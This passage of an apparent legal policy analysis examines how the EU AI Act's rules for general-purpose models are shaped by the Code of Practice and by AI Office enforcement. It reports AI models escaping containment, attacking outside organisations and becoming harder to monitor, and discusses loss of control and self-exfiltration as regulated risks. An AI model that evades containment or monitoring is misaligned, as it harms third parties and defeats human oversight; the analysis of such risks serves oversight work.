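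Even with new guidelines, the company would have a good argument under Article 3(63) that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. In ordinary usage, a model that works only on proteins is specialised, and the term "general-purpose" has to exclude some models. The Commission's best reply would rely on recital 98 and the number of different tasks ESM3 can perform. A court could accept either reading, though the company's seems somewhat stronger. The research exclusion is a smaller obstacle because some of ESM3's licences allow commercial use, which makes it harder to argue that the model exists solely for research.

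The scientific panel cannot bring in a specialised model by issuing an alert, since both grounds in Article 90 require a general-purpose model. An earlier report on biological tools and the AI Act, co-written by panel member Cassidy Nelson, also found that specialised models fit the Act poorly. The same problem applies to other biological models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and RFdiffusion, which designs proteins.

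### Do such tools add much risk?

Researchers disagree about whether this gap in the Act is dangerous. According to Qureshi and colleagues, *The reality of AI and biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add much real-world risk. The paper also points to a shortage of robust models for assessing the risk. On this view, a tool matters only if it changes the outcome of the whole chain by itself.

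Qureshi and colleagues reply by citing earlier work by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who showed mathematically that making several steps easier can raise the overall chance of success, given certain assumptions about how attackers and attacks are distributed. In a simplified example, an attacker must complete seven independent steps and has a 50% chance at each, so the overall chance is 1 in 128. If a tool raises four of those chances to 60%, the overall chance roughly doubles, to about 1 in 62.

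The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics' case. If one of the other three steps has only a 1% chance of success, the tool doubles the overall chance, but only from 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 3,100. Whether that is worth regulating depends on how many people might try and how much harm a success would do. The example also assumes that the tool helps people who would otherwise struggle. People with enough expertise to use ESM3 well may need it least, although Qureshi and colleagues think language models could partly make up for novices' lack of expertise.

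Their evidence about ESM3 is limited. They rated each step by judgement, using ESM3's documentation, and did not measure whether ESM3 helps anyone. They also acknowledge that their model of an attack combines the practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, getting laboratory access and avoiding detection, into a single step. This may be enough to justify investigating biological models, but to defend a designation in court the Commission would need stronger evidence, such as controlled trials comparing how people perform on harmless laboratory tasks with and without the tool.

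## Who decides which risks model providers must address?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not list them. The list comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote at the Commission's request. They chose four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Parliament and the Council never voted on this list, and several politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to an earlier version.

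### The duties in Article 55

Providers of systemic-risk models have four duties under Article 55. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may arise from the model's development, sale or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
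- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties refers to a particular risk. One provider could concentrate on pathogens and another on election disinformation, and both could cite the Act's broad definition of systemic risk. The legislature left the detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56(2), a code should help identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and set out how providers assess and manage them.

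### Four fixed risks and a search for others

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the four compulsory risks as follows:

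1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

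The first three are standard examples of catastrophic risk. Manipulation is a mixed category because it covers both election interference and attempts to deceive a head of government in a crisis.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from the five categories of harm in the Act's definition and list the risks their model could pose. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Each company then decides which risks on its list are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code also lists features that weigh in favour of treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that happens quickly, is hard to reverse or can be caused by a few people.

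Suppose a provider asks whether its new model might discriminate on a large scale. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased output from one leading model could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, so the risk easily meets the conditions on impact and scale. But older and smaller models are biased too, so the provider could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would have to describe its reasoning to the AI Office, but could then stop considering the risk. It would still have to consider biological weapons, even if it believed that older models helped attackers just as much.

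| | The four listed risks | Other risks, such as discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company consider it? | Yes | Yes, as part of its search |
| Can the company decide it is not systemic? | No | Yes, with reasons |
| How does it judge acceptability? | Measurable capability tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
| Must it analyse and mitigate the risk? | Yes | Only if it has identified the risk as systemic |

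### Deciding whether to release a model

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. A company might use three tiers for biological risk: the model repeats textbook knowledge, it helps a novice through difficult laboratory work, or it helps an expert improve a pathogen. If tests put a new model in the second tier, the company applies the safeguards it planned for that tier. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.

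If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Article 55 doesn't mention acceptable levels of risk or stopping a release, so this requirement may be the Code's most important addition to the Act. But the company sets the risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. It has to justify its choices, but two companies can still accept different levels of risk.

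Many experts think risk limits set by a third party would be effective. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 safety measures. Between 51% and 78%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such limits, with an immediate halt for any model that crossed them, would effectively reduce the risk. The survey measured opinions rather than results, and only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry.

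Signatories describe their tiers and procedures in a safety framework, which they must complete at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. They send the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the framework at least once a year. For each model, they write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation fail, and how the model performed in tests. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

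The AI Office receives these documents but does not approve releases. A company it considers to be acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, so officials could receive the full test results after customers have started using the model.

Signatories must secure their models against at least insiders and non-state attackers. The Code describes the non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Signatories must protect against foreign intelligence services only if they count them among "other expected threat actors". A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

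The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code's incident rules therefore cover fundamental rights regardless of which risks the company identified.

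### How the list changed between drafts

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, among them Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The drafters also held workshops with model providers and met representatives of the member states and Parliament.

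The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Over the next eight months, the drafters changed how they treated discrimination and threats to democracy. Meyer (2025) traces the changes through the first three drafts in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

| Version | Discrimination | Disinformation and democracy |
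|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Systemic risk | Large-scale disinformation is a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, is a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Manipulation is compulsory; wider risks to democratic processes are optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Company must consider it | Manipulation is compulsory; company must consider wider risks |

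Some groups thought that even the Code's first draft gave too much weight to catastrophic risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the list favoured severe risks with little evidence behind them over harms to fundamental rights that were already happening. It expected companies to concentrate on whatever the Code highlighted. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, similarly warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the same draft that work on speculative risks would leave few resources for better-documented ones.

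The Act did not dictate the final selection of risks in the Code. Uuk and colleagues based their survey on four risks from recital 110: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; and bias and discrimination. Only the first is on the Code's list under the same name.

Loss of control was the most disputed of the four risks that survived. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft compared it to science fiction and argued that there was no scientific consensus on how a company could prove it had taken due care. The comparison to science fiction is now harder to defend. In 2026 rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face itself, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that such incidents will probably recur, as Uuk reports. The objection about proving due care is stronger,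 because a company can test whether a model resists shutdown in an experiment without learning how it will behave elsewhere.

### The objection from the Act's negotiators

In March 2025 eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen about the third draft. They included Parliament's lead negotiator Brando Benifei and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. They protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*).

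Their main argument was that the drafters had confused classifying a model with deciding which risks its provider must assess. High-impact capabilities help determine which models face the strictest duties. Once a model is in that class, they argued, its provider must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights, which the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions. They also cited the Court of Justice's border-patrol judgment, C-355/10, for the principle that only the legislature may lay down a law's essential rules.

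Rights groups made related complaints. The joint letter in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) criticised the drafters for moving child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to a voluntary appendix. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called the draft an international outlier because the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, treated privacy as a systemic risk.

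The drafters were conciliatory at first. According to Meyer, Schaake praised the letter's wording on the law's scope and promised more discussion, while the Commission declined to take a position until it had the final draft. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter gave a fuller answer in July, in a statement published with the final text. In their view, the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. They also asked the Commission to say publicly that the systemic-risk duties apply only to such risks.

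The drafters have the stronger argument about the Act's wording. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the negotiators' letter does not address those words. But the same article mentions fundamental rights, so a reading that always left them optional would give part of the definition no effect. The final Code avoids this by requiring every signatory to consider them. The drafters' argument also doesn't fully explain their own list, which makes manipulation a compulsory risk but not discrimination, even though less advanced models are capable of both.

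The appeal to C-355/10 is weaker because that case concerned binding Council rules on coercive powers. Companies can decline to sign the Code, and the legislature itself had asked for a code that identified systemic risks.

### Did the Code redirect the Act?

The Code redirected the Act in practice, though it did not change the law. The Act covers the same companies as before, but the Code changed which risks they must address and how. A signatory must spend money on testing for biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, and must hold back a model that it judges too dangerous. It can deal with the risk of discrimination by setting out its reasoning in a few pages. The Commission did this without a delegated act, so neither Parliament nor the Council could veto it.

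The legislature had already mentioned weapons, hacking and loss of control in recital 110, so one could object that the drafters redirected nothing. The risks did come from the recital, but it does not rank them, and a company that relied on it alone could have chosen its own priorities.

The change is also easier to reverse than a change in the law. Later drafters could put discrimination back on the compulsory list. The AI Office could also find that a signatory breached Article 55 by dismissing a serious risk to fundamental rights, because a voluntary code cannot narrow a statutory duty. Outsiders can hardly tell how companies have used their discretion, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

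Parliament and the Council have since dealt with one of the rights groups' complaints themselves. In 2026 they banned AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and the ban applies whether or not a provider considers the risk systemic.

### What signing the Code means in law

A company that signs the Code promises to follow it and can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Since the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Commission can no longer give the Code general validity by approving it. European standards for general-purpose models would create a presumption of compliance, and the Code's third draft described the Code as a possible temporary substitute until those standards exist.

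A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. In practice, the AI Office is likely to judge non-signatories against the Code too. It sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A company that skipped a loss-of-control assessment would therefore need a good explanation even if it hadn't signed.

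When the Commission assesses a code under the amended Article 56(6), it must check whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. It must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives.

### Who has signed?

On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced about 26 signatories to the Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

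Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. It argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories either. These gaps matter for catastrophic risk because all three have released powerful models that anyone can download.

Companies have some incentive to sign the Code of Practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

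### How the Code can change

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office can encourage and facilitate updates to the Code, but it cannot impose a new version on existing signatories. The third draft stated that an update would apply only to companies that signed it. If the Office added a fifth compulsory risk, such as models that automate AI research, a company could stay with the version it had already signed. The current Code treats the ability to automate AI research only as a possible source of other risks and as one route to loss of control.

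In July 2025, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would be due in mid-2027. As of early December 2026, the July 2025 text is still in force, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a revision.

For now the AI Office is developing the Code through interpretation. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which first met on 30 January 2026 to coordinate on guidance and technical developments (Bertuzzi, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, 2026). In October the Commission published a legal study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The study includes a detailed checklist and advice on what to do first.

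Interpretation can make a vague commitment stricter without companies having to sign a new one. For example, the Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so companies have to improve their tests as the science advances. It would be much harder to interpret the existing text as requiring companies to address a new risk.

### Can the Commission still impose common rules?

Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still adopt an implementing act that sets binding common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It can do so if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deems the code inadequate. The 2026 amendment left this power intact because it replaced only paragraph 6 of Article 56.

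The first situation did not arise. The second would require the Commission to change its mind, because it and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate. A company could argue that Article 56(9) was a safeguard for the Act's first year and has expired. The wording doesn't support this, since the deadline applies only to an unfinished code, and the Commission's duty to keep monitoring would mean little if it could never reach a different conclusion. When Parliament and the Council removed formal approval, they also kept a similar fallback for codes on labelling AI-generated content, which suggests that they meant to leave this power alone.

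The Code's adequacy depends on whether it covers the duties in the Act, so Meta's refusal to sign would not be enough reason to find it inadequate. Evidence that the Code no longer worked would be a better reason. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If companies that followed every commitment still could not detect dangerous behaviour, the Commission could reasonably conclude that the Code no longer ensured that they adequately assessed the risk of loss of control.

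Common rules would bind every provider, including Meta. The Commission could make the four risks compulsory, prescribe minimum tests, and perhaps set common capability tiers in place of each company's own. It could not add duties that Article 55 does not contain, such as a licence before release. It also could not safely declare fundamental rights optional. The negotiators' argument from C-355/10 would have much more force against a binding act, because the Commission would be narrowing a definition that only the legislature can change.

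The procedure also differs from the one for delegated acts. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft and can block it by qualified majority. If there were no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission would probably have to take rules on human safety to an appeal committee before adopting them. Parliament can object that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but it has no veto, and the Commission may adopt the draft after reviewing it. Fifteen governments representing 65% of the EU's population could therefore approve a binding list of risks that most of Parliament opposed.

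## How much freedom does the AI Office have in what it enforces?

The AI Office decides which model providers to question, test and penalise, and the Act rarely requires it to open a case. Its enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office could spend nearly all its time on the risks of biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, or nearly all of it on copyright and paperwork, without any change to the Act or the Code.

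### A department of the Commission

The Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Lucilla Sioli, a career official, became its first director in 2024. Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, is the commissioner politically responsible for the Office. The Office's decisions are legally the Commission's, so the commissioners can decide an important case together.

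Article 88 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*) gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on models. The Commission must entrust this work to the Office, but it keeps the right to organise its own departments, so it can move staff, merge units or replace the director. Commissioners can also instruct the Office's officials, whereas EU law forbids governments to instruct national data protection authorities.

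Member states cannot order the Office to drop a case either, because the treaties forbid the Commission from taking instructions from governments. But commissioners need those governments' support for other laws, so they have reason to consider their wishes.

The Office also promotes AI. In November 2026 it briefed the Act's advisory forum on its innovation work as well as its enforcement, according to Uuk. The European Commission announced that the Office has also invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of EU innovation hubs. The Office therefore has to police companies such as Mistral while also wanting them to succeed.

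Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that central enforcement also has the advantage of avoiding the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which is split among 27 national authorities with uneven resources. Because only one authority supervises its models, a frontier developer cannot look for a lenient national regulator.

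### What the Office must establish first

The Commission may use any of the following powers over model providers, but doesn't have to.

| Power | What must come first |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | For documents the Act already requires, nothing; for anything else, a need for it in order to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model to check compliance (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board; earlier information proved insufficient |
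| Evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board |
| Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Request mitigation of a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
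| Make a provider's commitments binding (Article 93) | The provider of a systemic-risk model has offered them in a structured dialogue |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach; preliminary findings; a chance for the provider to respond |

An information request is the easiest enforcement step to justify. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider has to reply, and remains responsible if its lawyers send something misleading. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a formal request.

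Evaluations let officials test a model instead of relying on the provider's account of it. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request access through an API (a connection for outside software) or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, including members of the scientific panel. For an ordinary model, the AI Office must find the provider's information insufficient before it evaluates. This condition doesn't apply when the Office is investigating risks to the EU from a systemic-risk model, so it hardly restricts the Office in frontier cases.

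The Commission has since adopted detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine. They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and cover technical access, the choice of experts and the provider's right to see the file. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes an earlier draft that also allowed access to model weights and, in urgent cases, interim measures.

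Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can request mitigation, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, this makes it easier to remove a model from the market than to demand a better safeguard. A court would be unlikely to accept that in an ordinary case, because EU law requires authorities to choose the mildest measure that works. The wording could be useful in an emergency. If a model were attacking hospital networks, for example, officials could restrict it without first completing weeks of tests.

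Under Article 93, the Commission can request compliance with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider's risk assessment is poor, the Office must therefore either evaluate the model and then request mitigation, obtain commitments from the provider, or fine it for breaching Article 55.

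Providers risk fines if they ignore a "request" under Article 93. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it breaches the Act, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same limit for all four.

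Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of it, although the fine has to be proportionate to the breach.

Christoph describes information requests, evaluations and measures as a sequence of escalating steps. The Office will probably work in that order, but the law only partly requires it. For example, the Commission does not have to evaluate a model or request a corrective measure before it fines the provider for failing to report a serious incident. Article 94 does give providers procedural rights, including a chance to be heard before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases.

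### Who can push the Office to act?

The Commission "may" use these powers but is not required to, so it would be very hard to get a court to order it to use them. EU courts have long let the Commission set priorities in competition cases, and they would probably do the same here.

Several groups can press the Office to act but cannot compel it. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. A national authority that needs help with its own work can ask the Commission to use its powers. The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. Members of the public have no express right to complain about a model, though artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests they might complain to a national authority, which could pass the matter on.

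The Commission slightly limited its own freedom by stating in its 2025 guidelines that, for companies that have signed an adequate code, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow it. Most of the risks that the Code requires signatories to address are catastrophic, so this policy directs officials toward those risks when they examine a signatory's safety work. It might also make officials slower to notice a danger that the Code does not mention.

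### A wider remit over AI systems

The European Union's 2026 amendment gave the Office sole authority over many AI systems, in addition to models. One group covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. Within this group, national authorities remain responsible for AI in critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice, and for some uses by police, border authorities and banks. The other group covers systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

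The Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. Article 75a lets its officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to explain a system or preserve data. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary.

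The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when explaining how to set fines for model providers, but does not clearly allow them. A developer could therefore owe a further penalty for each day it refused to cooperate over its chatbot, but would risk only a single fine for refusing access to its model.

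Article 75b allows a company under investigation to offer commitments. The Office can make these binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on false information.

The Office has less discretion over systems than over models. It can choose whether to investigate a system, but if it finds a breach it "shall" adopt a decision saying so, though a fine is optional. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach and asks the Office to look into it, the Office must take "utmost account" of the request and announce within four months whether it will act. Article 88 sets no deadline for answering a similar request about a model.

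### Help or distraction?

The wider remit could help with frontier risk because the same officials now supervise a model and the products its developer builds on it. An agent may escape its restrictions because of the model, the software around it or its permissions, and an authority that saw only one of these could miss the cause.

Evidence gathered from a product might also support a case about a model. Article 75a restricts the use of such evidence to the purposes of the AI Act, and the model rules are part of the Act. A provider would probably object that officials had inspected its chatbot to avoid the limits in Articles 91 and 92. Officials could enter an OpenAI or Anthropic office in Dublin for an inspection, but not either company's headquarters in San Francisco.

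Most of the AI Office's new work concerns harms other than catastrophic risk. For the systems it supervises, the Office must now enforce the transparency duties and the bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and it must later enforce the high-risk requirements. It will also be responsible for pre-sale assessments of some high-risk systems, which independent bodies must carry out and providers must pay for. It may also set up an EU-level sandbox, a supervised programme for testing AI systems that gives priority to smaller companies.

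Deadlines could make some cases hard for the AI Office to postpone. Suppose a platform's image generator produces sexual deepfakes in the same week that a developer submits a weak assessment of loss-of-control risk. The deepfakes have identifiable victims, and a national authority can demand an answer within four months. Perhaps only the developer and the Office know about the weak assessment.

The amendment will probably distract the Office from frontier risk unless the Commission protects the staff working on that risk. The inspection powers are valuable, but they came with a much larger caseload.

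### The first test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Office then sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August.

The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September. Asked that day about the OpenAI incidents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called on providers to bring their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU, though that could determine whether there was anything to recall.

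At a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the scientific panel discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. At about the same time, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

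The European Commission says the Office, using some questions from the panel, asked the companies:

- for all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether the incidents had affected the EU;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office's requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had also asked about models becoming harder to monitor.

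These questions are a clear example of the Office redirecting the Act through its choice of priorities. It focused its most prominent early case on loss of control and brought in outside scientists to help write the questions. It could instead have begun with late copyright policies or incomplete summaries of training data.

The Commission has not yet announced a formal investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

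Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, so its requests have some force even while that dispute continues. A company could argue that it does not have to answer questions about exempt activities, but doing so would be a considerable risk until the courts settle the point.

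The Office can test a model without first opening a formal investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models in the systemic-risk class, so the Office could evaluate one under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced an evaluation.

### What the open letter asks for next

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", which, in Uuk's summary, runs from evaluations to market removal and fines.

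The signatories also want the EU to be able to check companies' declarations and to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. They argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

The Commission could meet the first demand with its existing powers. The second mainly needs money and specialists, because Article 92 already allows officials to test models. The third requires diplomacy, which is outside the Office's enforcement work. The European Council cannot order the Commission to recall a model, but its members have a large say in the EU budget and could make it easier for commissioners to act against American companies.

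An evaluation would be the most useful next step. It could show whether the safeguards the companies have added since the summer work, and it would provide the basis that Article 93 requires for a request to mitigate the risk. A quick recall would impress the public, but officials would have to defend it with evidence that came largely from the companies.

### People and money

The Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each model on Epoch AI's incomplete list of models above the compute threshold. They also have to read safety frameworks, follow incidents and deal with companies that can assign a whole team to answer a single letter.

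If a thorough evaluation took six officials three months, the whole unit could complete 24 a year if it did nothing else, or 12 if half its time went to other work. Developers release and update models much faster than that, so the choice of which models to test largely determines which risks officials will see.

Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than four times the 36 people in the evaluation unit, though the figure covers other supervisory work too. Pour Demain is campaigning for stronger enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral, but 36 people seem too few to test the leading models regularly.

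Outside contractors can fill part of the gap. In a July 2025 tender, the Commission offered about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, in six lots that included chemical and biological risks, cyber offence and loss of control. Buying tests in these fields is another way to redirect enforcement, because officials can act more easily on a risk they know how to measure. But €9 million is small compared with what frontier developers spend, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess their models.

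The Commission does not appear to have published a separate budget for supervising models. The 2026 amendment requires that the Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so annual negotiations over EU spending still determine the amount. In recital 29, the legislature also called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on systems, but the Act has no similar provision for models.

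### How long would a choice of priorities last?

The AI Office can change its enforcement priorities faster than any legal text can be changed. It was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, while the objection period alone for a delegated act normally lasts three months.

Finishing a case takes much longer than opening one. Christoph compares the Office's position with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, whose main duties began to apply to very large platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and other cases followed, but none produced a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long, the decision would come in early 2029, when the models involved would be long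 out of date.

The early cases against platforms may still have changed companies' behaviour. Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. AI developers might respond similarly, but if the Office asked questions and then did nothing, that would be an equally clear signal that they could take the law less seriously.

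A new Commission could change the AI Office's priorities without repealing any law. The current Commission's term ends in late 2029, and the next one could assign the same officials to deepfakes, consumer complaints or help for European start-ups. The scientific panel could change sooner, because the Commission appoints its members and their terms end in June 2028. The current chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has worked for years on extreme risks from technology, and a different panel might suggest different questions.

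Trade pressure is a more immediate threat, since both companies in the first test are American. After the X fine, US officials accused the EU of attacking American companies, and the US trade office threatened restrictions on European service firms. There is no public evidence that such threats have changed a case under the AI Act. But the Commission both enforces the Act and negotiates trade agreements, so the same commissioners would have to weigh a recall against possible tariffs. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hoped in November that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make a global AI agreement easier.

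A shortage of experts could reverse the Office's priorities without any political decision. If a handful of specialists in biological risk left for better-paid jobs at AI companies, officials might keep asking about the subject but be unable to judge the answers.

Some enforcement outcomes would last beyond the Commission that produced them. If the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 55 covers a failure to contain a model during testing, later Commissions would have to work with that interpretation. Commitments that the Commission makes binding under Article 93 would also remain in place. Unlike Article 75b, which applies to systems, Article 93 does not list grounds for reopening a case, and Article 101 does not expressly mention fines for breaking such commitments. If the Commission accepted weak commitments from a frontier developer in 2027, a stricter successor could find it hard to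 demand more.

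## Have delegated acts redirected other EU laws?

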